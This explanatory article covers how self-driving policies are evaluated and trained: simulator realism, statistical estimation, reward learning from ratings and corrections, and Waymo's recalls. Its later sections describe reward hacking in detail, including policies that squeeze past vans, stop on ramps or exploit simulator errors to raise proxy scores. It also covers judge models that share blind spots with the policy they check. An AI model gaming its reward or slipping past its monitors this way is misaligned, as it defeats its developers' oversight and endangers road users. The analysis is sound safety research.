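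The older scores don't measure how much memory a policy uses or how long it takes to plan. KE:SAI points out that a policy could do well on NAVSIM while using far more memory than a car's computer has, or planning too slowly. AlpaSim's 2026 challenge therefore limits policies to 16 gibibytes of graphics memory and sets a target of ten plans a second.

### Out of the simulator

Aich and colleagues ran their comparison with physical vehicles, but not on a public road. In one test, a small wheeled robot drove short routes on a level floor under constant lighting, past traffic lights and mechanical toys such as robots and dinosaurs. In the other, a large radio-controlled car drove along an uneven pedestrian plaza, with five turns and three people crossing its path.

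On the level floor, the researchers' uncertainty-weighted error predicted every outcome they measured better than the older measures did. On the plaza, it best predicted whether the car completed the route, but the plain difference between the policy's actions and a person's was a better predictor of the overall driving score. The advantage of the uncertainty-weighted error was less clear on the plaza, which had the bumps and changing weather that simulators tend to leave out. The researchers leave full-size vehicles in complex city traffic to future work.

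Waabi, which develops self-driving vehicles, runs paired tests in which a full-size vehicle drives a scenario on a test track and the same system drives a copy of it in the company's simulator. Pairing is a good design because any difference in the driving should then come from the simulation. With enough pairs, the average difference shows the simulation's bias, and the spread around that average shows the random error.

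A correlation alone could miss that bias. Suppose a car passes a parked van three times on the track, leaving gaps of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, and in simulation it leaves 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The correlation is 1, but the simulated car always leaves 30 centimetres more room than the real one.

Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, told Axios that Waabi's simulator had achieved a realism score of 99.7%, which reflects how closely the system's driving in simulation matches its driving in the real world (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*). The company devised both the test and the score. The remaining 0.3% could be a slight difference in every scenario or a serious one in a few, which the score can't distinguish, and the second would be far more worrying.

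The figure also measures whether the vehicle drives the same way on the track and in simulation, not whether it drives well. A system that passed too close to the van in both would get a perfect score for realism. A company can also make this comparison only for events it can stage. It can park a van on a track and have somebody open the door on cue, but it can't stage a startled cyclist's reaction or the rare events that developers most want a simulator for.

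Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of AI in physical machines, told Axios that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. He added that designing robotaxis with synthetic data creates risks nobody fully understands. "You have AI talking to AI," he said. "Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, said only testing can show whether a simulated world is good enough, and she thinks companies do too little of it. She especially criticized using simulated data both to build such a world and to validate it.

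*Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, describes an open-source counterpart to Gigaflow that matches its benchmark results. But planning benchmarks are simulations, even when they start from recorded traffic, so recent successes in simulation don't show how closely simulated scores agree with human judgment or real-world driving.

Waabi's paired test provides some ground truth, since one half of each pair is a real drive. Urtasun argues that companies should have to prove their simulators are realistic before regulators accept simulated tests as evidence of safety. But her test covers staged scenarios, and Koopman worries mostly about hazards that nobody thought to stage.

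Waymo answered with its safety record. According to its own peer-reviewed research, its cars had ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million driverless miles, and 13 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is the strongest real-world evidence that either company offered, but it measures the cars directly and the simulator only indirectly, because the cars' safety also depends on road testing, expert review and the separate program that can block a dangerous plan. Much of the mileage probably predates the World Model that Waymo announced in February 2026. The company said only one thing about the simulator itself, that its internal benchmarks show the highest level of realism to date.

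A developer could answer Koopman more directly by making predictions. Before its cars start driving in a new city, it could publish how often its simulator predicts they will brake hard, block traffic or pass too close to a parked vehicle, and afterwards publish how often they did.

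## How should a few costly judgements be combined with many cheap ones?

A developer wants to know the average gap its car leaves beside parked vans. It has measured 100 real passes and can simulate 10,000 more. The average of the real passes is uncertain because it depends on which vans the car happened to meet. The simulator can cover far more vans, but it may add 30 centimetres to every gap. If the developer pooled all 10,100 passes, nearly all of that error would end up in the result.

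A statistical method called *control variates* avoids this by using the simulator only to check whether the 100 real scenes were typical. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper led by researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA, adapted it to self-driving cars and other robots. It works like this:

1. The car drives n real scenes, and the developer measures a result F in each, such as the gap beside the van.
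2. The developer simulates the same n scenes and measures the same result there, called G.
3. The developer simulates k further scenes of the same kind, which have no real test to go with them.
4. The developer compares the two simulated averages and adjusts the real average to match:

estimate = average F + β × (average G in the k scenes − average G in the n scenes)

β measures how strongly the real results follow the simulated ones. Suppose the real passes average 1.00 metres. In simulation, the same passes average 1.30 metres and the 10,000 others average 1.36, so the real tests were evidently on slightly tighter streets than usual. If the real gap grows by a centimetre for every centimetre in simulation, β is close to 1 and the estimate is 1.06 metres. The simulator's 30-centimetre error cancels out because it is in both simulated averages.

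### What a simulated scene is worth

With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

Var(F) is how much the real result varies from scene to scene, and ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. Without a simulator the variance would be Var(F)/n, so the middle factor is the fraction of that variance that remains when the simulator is used.

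The best β minimizes the sum of two variances. The part of the real results that the simulator can't predict contributes Var(F − βG)/n, and averaging over only k simulated scenes contributes β²Var(G)/k. This β equals the slope of the line that best predicts F from G, multiplied by k/(k + n).

For 100 real and 10,000 simulated scenes, k/(k + n) is 0.99. If the correlation is 0.9, the middle factor is 1 − 0.81 × 0.99, or 0.198, and the 100 real tests are worth 100/0.198, or about 505. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth only about 133. Unlimited simulated scenes would raise the first figure only to 526 and leave the second at about 133, so at that point the developer needs a simulator whose results correlate more closely with real ones.

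Here ρ is the correlation across scenes driven by a single policy, and a developer has to measure it on its own pairs. It differs from the correlations researchers use to compare benchmarks, such as Cao and colleagues' 0.89, which measures how well one score predicts another across 83 planners.

Luo and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget. Suppose a real test costs as much as 100 simulated ones, and the developer can afford 100 real tests. At a correlation of 0.9, the best split under their formula is about 83 real tests and 1,600 extra simulated scenes, which together are as informative as about 360 real tests. At 0.5, it is 95 real tests and 450 extra scenes, which are as informative as about 119. Even with the better simulator, more than four-fifths of the money goes to real driving.

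If the correlation is weak, the developer can train a small network, the *metric correlator*, to predict the real result from the simulated one and from features of the scene. The prediction then replaces G. Pairs used to train the network can't be reused in the estimate, so training it helps only if the correlation improves enough to make up for the lost pairs.

In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, so simulation was almost no help. Training a correlator on 50 of the 200 pairs raised the correlation to 0.62, but this left fewer pairs for the estimate, and the variance fell by only about 6%. On nuPlan, where open-loop tests stood in for simulation and closed-loop runs for real driving, the researchers could also train the correlator on other kinds of scene, which kept all the needed pairs available for the estimate.

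### 138 drives in place of 807

Luo and colleagues tried the method on recordings from road tests of an end-to-end driving policy. Their simulator rebuilt each recorded scene, replayed the first two seconds, and let the policy drive for the next eight. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives from junctions, plus 781 further simulated scenes, and 75 pairs from bends, plus 423 further simulated scenes. For both junctions and bends, they estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the middle of the lane. The method cut the variance of these estimates by 69.5% to 82.9% compared with averaging the real drives alone.

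Variance fell most for the distance to the nearest vehicle at junctions. The estimate moved from 10.56 to 9.59, and its standard error, the square root of the variance, fell from 1.02 to 0.42. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 807 real drives, rather than 138, to be this certain without the simulator.

The correlation was already 0.995, so they fitted no correlator and kept all 138 pairs for the estimate. The formula above then gives about 870 drives rather than 807. The figure of 807 matches the ratio of the two measured variances, since 138 × 1.0374/0.1776 is about 806. The formula assumes that the extra scenes vary exactly as much as the paired ones, which is never quite true of a sample.

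Even with a perfect simulator, the 138 drives would have been worth only 919 drives, because there were only 919 scenes in total. More simulation would have helped a great deal, since with 10,000 extra scenes and the same correlation, the 138 drives would have been worth nearly 5,900.

But few other measures are likely to correlate this well. The distance to the nearest vehicle depends largely on where the other vehicles are, which the simulator takes from the recording. Whether the car brakes too hard depends more on how the policy reacts to its inputs, which is probably harder to reproduce.

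The method also estimates averages, so developers have to test for rare disasters separately, as Luo and colleagues stress. If a car hits an opening door in one pass in 100,000, 138 real passes will almost certainly include no such crash. F is then 0 in every pair, so β is also 0, and the estimated crash rate is 0 however many crashes the simulator shows.

The scenes also have to be a representative sample of where the car will drive, but developers tend to record the interesting ones. If the extra simulated vans were all in narrow streets, the adjustment would reflect that choice of scenes rather than anything unusual about the real tests.

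The same arithmetic would apply if F were a rater's mark instead of a road-test result, and G were the mark that a reward model predicts. If raters marked 100 of a new policy's plans, and the reward model scored those and 10,000 others, the developer would get a better estimate of the average mark without taking on the reward model's overall bias. Luo and colleagues note that other researchers have used a similar method, *prediction-powered inference*, to reduce the human labelling needed to evaluate language models.

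### Corrections that outweigh a cheap reward

A corrected average doesn't tell a policy what to do behind a particular van. For training, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combined a cheap reward with a small number of corrections from a person. In their method, ICoPro, the policy gives each action a value and chooses the action with the highest. Training repeats three steps:

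1. The policy drives, and a program picks a few short segments of the recording. In each one, the person can mark a better action at some moment, or move on if nothing needs correcting.
2. The policy trains on all the corrections so far, until it chooses the person's action in 98% of the corrected situations.
3. The policy trains on the cheap reward through ordinary reinforcement learning, which also spreads the value of each correction to the situations that lead up to it. The corrections stay in the training, so that the reward doesn't undo them.

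Unlike a safety driver, the person doesn't have to watch the policy drive or react in time.

The corrections enter steps 2 and 3 through a *margin loss*. For a situation s in which the person chose action a*, the loss is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a, and m(a) is 0 for the person's action and 0.05 for every other action. Suppose the policy gives "speed up" a value of 0.60 and "change lane" a value of 0.50, and the person chose to change lane. The loss is (0.60 + 0.05) − 0.50, or 0.15. It reaches 0 only when the value of changing lane is at least 0.05 higher than that of any other action.

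In step 3, training adds this loss to the reward's own objective. The reward has most of the influence except where the person has given a correction. There, the loss counteracts the reward, and the policy usually learns to follow the correction, though this isn't guaranteed. A developer who trusts one signal more can give it a larger weight. The method also applies the loss to uncorrected situations, using the action that a recent copy of the policy would choose as a substitute label.

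Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on a simulated five-lane highway, where the car could change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. In the main tests, a program gave 1,500 corrections over 150,000 steps. The researchers tried five proxy rewards, some of which scored speed and lane changes while others only penalized crashes. With each, ICoPro drove nearly as well as the program that corrected it. Policies trained on the proxy rewards alone were unstable and often settled on worse driving. ICoPro also crashed less than an adapted version of HG-DAgger, which learned from the corrections alone.

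Simpler versions of ICoPro, without step 2 or without the substitute labels, did about as well as the full method on the highway. The full method had a clearer advantage in harder Atari games.

A person then replaced the program and gave fewer than 500 corrections. The cheap reward was −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, while the person's instructions were to drive as fast as possible without crashing and to overtake where possible.

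| Training | Average speed (possible range 19 to 30) | Drives with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the person's corrections only | 27.9 | 41% |
| ICoPro, with the corrections and the cheap reward | 29.0 | 22% |

The reward contained nothing about speed, so the policy must have learned to drive fast from the corrections. Adding the reward roughly halved the crashes. But the policy still crashed in 22% of drives, though each lasted at most 50 steps, which is very poor driving even allowing for its instructions.

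ICoPro still performed well when the researchers replaced up to about a quarter of the program's corrections with random actions. Jiang and colleagues expect a person and a cheap reward to be wrong in different situations, so that each can make up for the other's errors.

That is less likely to work if the reward has a consistent bias. EPDMS, for example, repeatedly scores waiting behind a van higher than passing it. If a person corrected ten of those scenes, a reward based on EPDMS would still score waiting higher in the others. The substitute labels might make this worse, because they repeat what the policy already prefers.

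### Paying for an answer

ICoPro picks its segments at random. A developer who can ask only a few hundred questions would do better to ask them where an answer could change the driving. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple form of this choice. Its agent earns a reward for every action but observes the reward only if it makes a query, which has a fixed cost. The agent tries to maximise total reward minus total query cost, so a query is worth making if the answer is expected to improve later decisions by more than the query costs.

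That value is hard to calculate, and considering one question at a time gives the wrong answer. Suppose the marks so far average 7 for waiting behind vans and 6 for passing them. One more mark for a pass will hardly ever reverse the order, so it seems worthless by itself. The policy therefore stops requesting marks, even though ten more might well have reversed the order.

Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many questions in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up. Their policy is to ask only if the total cost of those questions is less than the expected loss from settling on the current favourite, multiplied by an adjustable constant (taken as 1 here). Suppose catching up would take ten marks at 2 points each, a total of 20 points, and settling now would lose an expected 0.05 points per van. Asking is then worthwhile for a car that will meet 1,000 more vans,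 where the expected loss is 50 points, but not for one that will meet 100, where it is 5.

Some answers can't affect the choice between plans. Every plan in the van scene starts with the car coming up behind the van, so a mark for that moment doesn't help to choose between passing and waiting. Krueger and colleagues built a small test world like this, with one long path and a fork at the end, where only the last two positions are worth asking about. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, in which the fork comes early and the policy should ask everywhere, because all the later rewards matter to the first choice.

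These experiments used worlds with only a few positions, and Krueger and colleagues don't regard them as a rigorous test. Krueger and colleagues also assume that the answer comes at once and concerns only what the policy has just done. Waymo's raters give their scores long after the drive, but they can score plans that the car never carried out, so a developer has many more questions to choose from.

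### Questions that rule out the most

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied the same thinking to comparisons between simulated drives. They note that people often find it hard to demonstrate something like an aggressive manoeuvre or give it a numerical rating, but can say which of two manoeuvres they prefer. The method tracks which reward functions are still plausible and generates the pair of drives whose comparison should rule out the most of them.

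This would help in the earlier example, where three reward models agreed on every rated clip because near-misses and hard braking always occurred together. If a rater compares a drive that contains only a near-miss with one that contains only hard braking, either answer contradicts at least one of the models. A simulator can produce this pair even if the fleet has never recorded it. In Sadigh and colleagues' driving tests, the method found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't generate new drives.

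Working out the best question after every answer is slow. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) speeds this up by choosing ten questions at a time that don't repeat one another. Ten people each answered 150 questions about a simulated driving task, and about 70 were enough for the resulting driving to look safe and sensible. At seven or eight seconds per comparison, as in Kazantzidis and colleagues' study, 70 questions would take about nine minutes. However, the reward had only four features. A reward model that works from camera images has much more to learn and would need far more than 70 answers.

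Basu and colleagues computed 7,000 questions beforehand from 40 scenes and 19 plausible reward functions. Each drive was the best possible one under some reward function.

A system can also ask for preferences during the drive. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) tests this on a simulated crowded highway, with an adjustable threshold that trades the number of questions against driving quality. A program answered the questions, so the test doesn't show whether a safety driver could answer them while watching the road.

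### Many rough labels or a few good ones

A developer also has to decide how much of its budget to spend on good labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using language models that answered questions with two possible answers. A small model supplied *weak* labels, which were often wrong, and the good labels were the correct answers. A good label cost $1 in an invented currency and a weak one cost 10 cents. Mallen and Belrose trained a larger model on the weak labels first and then on the good ones.

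| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

A developer with a small budget should buy only weak labels, because it can't afford enough good ones to teach the model much. With a large budget, good labels alone work best. With a medium budget, the developer should buy both, because the model soon learns most of what it can from weak labels, and further money is then better spent on good ones. With a budget of $257, nine-tenths of the labels were weak, but they accounted for only about half of the money.

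Choosing which examples got good labels helped only a little. When Mallen and Belrose bought good labels for the examples the model was least sure about, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at $257 and didn't rise at all at $1,025. Including two examples in the model's prompt helped more at $65, raising accuracy from 70% to 75%.

Models that have already learned a lot need fewer good labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a standard test of general knowledge after training on only ten good labels. Seo and Joa's result fits this pattern, since they needed only 120 rated frames to adjust a model that had learned to drive from other data.

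A developer could follow the same order with a reward model, training it first on a large number of simulator scores and then on raters' marks. In driving, though, the cost difference is far greater than ten to one. Simulating a kilometre in Gigaflow costs a tiny fraction of a cent, so weak labels are almost free and nearly the whole budget can go to raters. The main question is then how many ratings are needed to correct the simulator's mistakes, such as scores that favour waiting behind vans. Mallen and Belrose's results can't answer this, because their experiments involved no driving and no reinforcement learning, which they expect to bring further difficulties.

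None of the training methods Mallen and Belrose compared averaged above 88% accuracy. They didn't study how to reach more than 99%, where they think good labels might matter more, because such labels settle the borderline cases, or less, because the model may already have a clear representation of the task. A developer whose car passes thousands of vans a day would need to know which is true, because even a 1% error rate would mean many mistakes a day.

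## What goes wrong when a system is trained hard against a stand-in?

A proxy signal that scores 99% of plans correctly can still produce a bad policy. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring plans more likely, including bad plans that the proxy scores highly by mistake. As training continues, wrongly scored plans can grow from 1% of the policy's plans to most of them.

Suppose a program scores plans for getting past the delivery van. It takes off points for slow progress, hard braking and leaving the lane, but none for a narrow gap unless the car touches the van. Before training, the policy makes four kinds of plan:

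| Plan | Share of plans before training | Rater's mark | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing out early and slow down beside the van | 30% | 9 | 8 |
| Wait behind the van | 40% | 7 | 7 |
| Swing out late and brake hard | 29% | 4 | 4 |
| Squeeze past at full speed with 10 centimetres to spare | 1% | 1 | 10 |

The correlation between the raters' marks and the proxy scores is 0.86 across these plans, weighted by how often the policy makes each one. A developer who checked the program against raters at this point would probably trust it. But training favours the plan with the highest score, and eventually the car squeezes past every van. By then the average proxy score has risen from 6.5 to 10, and the raters' average mark has fallen from 6.7 to 1.

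The developer's check measured agreement on plans that the trained policy no longer makes. Repeating the check on the new plans would expose the problem at once, but raters would have to mark them first. Researchers call this failure *reward hacking*, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Rewards that favour a crash

Some rewards are wrong before training starts. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and proposed eight checks for a reward. One check compares the total reward for a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. The researchers could calculate both totals for nine of the papers, and in seven of those the crash scored higher.

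When a car is rewarded for progress along its route, crashing can score higher than staying parked. Suppose the reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 4 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns 5 − 4 = 1 point, while one that stays parked earns 0.

Raising the penalty to 20 points fixes this, since the crash now totals −15. But the reward may still tolerate far too much risk. Knox and colleagues test for this by finding the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

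score for parking = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for crashing

In the example this is 0 = 10p − 15(1 − p), so p is 0.6. Out of ten trips, six succeed and four end in a crash halfway, which makes four crashes in 80 kilometres. Any car that crashes less than once every 20 kilometres therefore gets more reward on average by driving than by parking.

With a reward of this form, the break-even distance in kilometres equals the crash penalty in points. American drivers average roughly 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, so the penalty would have to be about 829,000 points to require driving that safe. Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still break even. One of the nine came from a racing game, and the researchers say it should not be judged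 by road standards.

A policy that still drives badly can also learn never to move if the penalty is very large. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the policy improves.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded a style of driving as well as its results, for example by penalising lane changes. Such a penalty discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used during tuning. If the team trains for longer, the policy may learn to exploit faults in the reward that never showed up during tuning.

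These papers are several years old, and most were academic experiments. But *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that developers paid too little attention to reward design. Weighted sums also remain in use. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a reward that adds six weighted terms, for progress, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, collisions, leaving the road and comfort. Whether progress can make up for a collision depends on the weights. EPDMS avoids this problem by multiplying the rest of the score by its collision score.

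### The car that wouldn't merge

A reward can also work well for a weak policy and fail for a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway with cars joining from a ramp. The policy controlled some of the joining cars, and the rest of the traffic followed a formula for human-like driving. The true goal was short journey times, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars.

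Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges and all 21 cars drive at 20 metres a second, the average speed is 20. If it stops and the others drive at 25, the average is 500/21, or about 23.8. Stopping therefore raises the proxy score, which is the average speed, even though the person in the stopped car never reaches their destination.

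Pan and colleagues tried four flawed rewards in traffic and increased the size of the network for each:

| Flaw in the reward | Effect of larger networks on the true goal |
|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No harm |
| Too small a penalty for lane changes | Sudden drop |
| Average speed in place of journey time | Sudden drop |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Sudden drop |

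A developer who tested progressively larger networks and extended the trend might have had no warning before the true score suddenly dropped. The true score also fell when a traffic policy could choose its acceleration in finer steps, while the proxy score stayed about the same.

They also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing each policy's choices with those of a small network they had already found acceptable. They measured how often each detector rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one; guessing would give 50%. For the policies trained on average speed, the three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. Each scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks, so none would be much use as an alarm. There were few policies (23 in the average-speed task, seven of them bad), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

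### Staying close to a trusted policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same merging task to define reward hacking more precisely. The definition starts with a base policy, which could be a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true goal when the base policy is driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did.

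For the merge, Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between average speed and short journeys, whereas Pan and colleagues had found a negative one. Laidlaw and colleagues used a model of human drivers, who almost never stop on a ramp for good, while Pan and colleagues used their own trained policies. A proxy's correlation depends on the driving being measured, so a report of the correlation has to describe that driving.

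Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on how much the true score can change:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The two gains are relative to the base policy, r is the correlation, and each σ is the standard deviation of a score under the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base. For a single choice like the one at the van, χ² is the sum of (new share)² / (old share) over all plans, minus 1.

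If the car always squeezes past the van, χ² is 1²/0.01 − 1, or 99. The formula then guarantees only that the average rater's mark falls by no more than about 6.9 points, which is no protection. The actual fall is 5.7 points. Suppose training instead cuts late swings from 29% to 9%, replacing them with careful passes, and changes nothing else. χ² is then 0.27, and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.5 points. The actual gain is 1 point.

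The remedy is therefore to subtract a penalty from the proxy reward that grows as the policy moves away from the base. Developers of language models already penalise differences in the choices a model makes. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for also counting the situations that a policy gets into, because a small change in its choices can lead to very different situations later. Their results for the merge are medians of five training runs:

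| Training | True score, in thousands (closer to 0 is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for different choices (KL divergence) | −1.33 |
| Average speed, with a penalty for different situations and choices (χ²) | −1.15 |
| The true goal | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the policy did 25 times as badly as the base. With either penalty, it did better than the base. In two other tasks, controlling a simulated pandemic and giving insulin to simulated patients, penalising choices alone brought little or no improvement. Cornelisse and colleagues' anchor, which kept self-play close to 30 minutes of human driving, penalises choices in this way.

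The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found using the true score. Developers who need a proxy can't calculate that score. The theorem suggests a strength, but it depends on r, which also takes some true scores to estimate. A few hundred human ratings might be enough to choose the strength directly or to estimate r, but the study doesn't test that.

Staying close to the base policy also limits what a new policy can learn. If the base policy has never passed a van, the theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that does.

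### Higher scores, worse plans

Two studies from 2026 look for the same problem in policies that plan from camera images. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined the PDM score, which gives no weight to driving in the right direction. They made 42 pairs of trajectories that matched in everything the score counts, but one trajectory in each pair drove against the direction of traffic for 8.8 metres on average. The average difference in score was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

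They then compared published policies before and after reinforcement learning. Jitter here is how much the planned direction wobbles, in radians.

| Policy | PDM score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.993 → 0.982 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.996 → 0.995 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.967 → 0.982 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

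ReCogDrive-2B's score rose, but it got worse on the three measures outside the score, while NoRD improved on all three. Zhu and colleagues suggest that NoRD had more room to improve because it started from a lower score. It may also have helped that NoRD can only choose from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving. Qwen-Drive, which worsened least, was trained with a reward that included closeness to the recorded path. Both features keep a policy near human driving, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend, though three policies aren't enough to show that this made the difference.

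The damage to ReCogDrive-2B is also smaller than it looks. The lane-keeping check penalises sensible passes around a stopped vehicle, so a lower mark doesn't always mean worse driving. When rescored with EPDMS, which includes direction and lane keeping, the same plans still scored higher than those of the policy's earlier version, at 0.854 compared with 0.834.

The jitter is harder to justify. It barely affects the score because the simulator's controller follows the plan only approximately, smoothing out the wobbles, and the program scores the resulting drive. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans of another policy, DiffusionDrive v2, they removed at least 70% of the jitter and changed the average score by less than 0.01. Training on such a score therefore does almost nothing to make a policy plan smoothly. A real car with a different controller might follow the wobbles more closely,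 and the researchers report that gains from training can reverse in closed-loop tests when the plans are carried out in a different way.

A policy can also exploit a score based on human marks. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, point out two ways this can happen when Waymo's Rater Feedback Score serves as a reward. First, the score doesn't check the driving between its two measurements. Second, it uses the best match among the rated trajectories, so a policy can learn to imitate whichever highly marked one is easiest to copy.

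For training, they therefore check the plan every second and replace the best match with a weighted sum over all the rated trajectories. The weights depend only on the raters' marks, so the policy can't change them by moving closer to one trajectory. With this reward and a method that makes the policy try eight kinds of manoeuvre in every scene, the standard score rose from 7.70 to 8.21 on 100 scenes not used in training.

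On all 438 rated scenes, including those used for training, the policy's score rose from 7.37 to 8.63. The policy improved much more on scenes whose marks it had trained on. The gap was wider for a competing policy, Curious-VLA, which gained 1.33 on all the scenes but only 0.15 on the unseen ones. This may be ordinary overfitting rather than exploitation of the scoring rules, but in either case a developer who looked only at the rated scenes would overestimate the improvement.

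### When the simulated world is wrong

Even a perfect judge can't prevent a policy from exploiting errors in the simulator. Suppose simulated oncoming cars always brake in time when the policy pulls out around the van. The policy can then get past sooner by pulling out in front of them without a collision, and the judge's verdict that nobody was hurt in the simulation is correct.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) similarly defines a simulated world as exploitable if one policy does better than another in the simulation but worse in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are very many possible policies, as there are for any large neural network. It also derives a "safe horizon", a length of simulation within which a developer can avoid a relaxed form of the problem. The proof shows that exploitation is possible, but it doesn't estimate how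 often driving policies exploit simulators in practice.

The risk is greater for simulators that are neural networks, such as the one Xiaomi uses to train its policy. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that these can generate implausible scenes, and that small errors build up over long simulations. For example, if a van ahead fades out of a generated scene after six seconds, the policy can learn to wait six seconds and then drive straight ahead.

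### When the driver and the judge share a blind spot

A developer can reduce these risks by having a separate model judge the policy's driving, provided the two make different mistakes. Suppose a car passes vans too closely 1 time in 1,000 and the judge misses 1 in 100 of those close passes. If the errors are independent, only 1 pass in 100,000 is both too close and undetected. But if both rely on the same model to interpret the scene, and it fails to detect a hand on a door handle, the judge may miss nearly every close pass, raising the undetected rate to almost 1 in 1,000. The developer's figures would then look better than with an independent judge, because fewer faults would be reported.

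Waymo adapts its Driver, Simulator and Critic from one base model, so this concern applies to all three. One of the company's further checks is a program in the car that can block a planned trajectory. Waymo describes it as independent, but also as "AI-based", and wrote in an earlier post that the base model produces "signals for trajectory validation". Waymo doesn't explain in either post whether the program uses those signals. If it does, all four systems could have some blind spots in common. Fixed limits based on physics and traffic law depend less on learned judgement, but the program still has to detect a person beside the van before it can apply them.

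The other checks bring in information from outside the model. Waymo consults experts before a release and collects feedback from riders and local communities. A resident can report a close pass that the model would miss. However, people notice only some faults, and only after the car is on the road.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Waymo published its description of the system in December 2025. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) reports that a spokesperson said it was meant as a detailed account for the AI community, not a response to bad press. Neither post gives figures for how many plans were blocked in the car or how often that program and the Critic miss the same fault. Outsiders can, however, read the recall reports Waymo files with NHTSA and the collision reports it files with regulators.

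### Faults found on the road

Waymo recalled its cars at least three times between December 2025 and June 2026 for faults in how they drove. The December recall was for illegally passing stopped school buses, but Waymo cars passed a stopped bus again in January, according to Geo.tv's *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). In at least one of the January cases, the car drove on because a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, and a software update to the car alone can't prevent that kind of error.

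The next recall, in May 2026, covered about 3,800 cars that could drive into floodwater on faster roads. It followed an incident on April 20, when an empty Waymo car entered a flooded lane during extreme weather in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said the incident led it to review other situations with high speeds and impassable water.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, counts 13 incidents. Geo.tv reports that they began in early April, in California and Arizona, and that the cars drove past signs closing the ramps. Some of the cars were carrying passengers. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple says their car sped through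 a construction zone with police following.

Waymo restricted freeway driving in May while it worked on the fault, then updated the software. News of the recall came on June 18, about ten weeks after the first incidents, though the restrictions reduced the danger before then. Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, describes the restriction as a pause in freeway service. Because of that pause, the absence of new incidents doesn't prove that the update worked.

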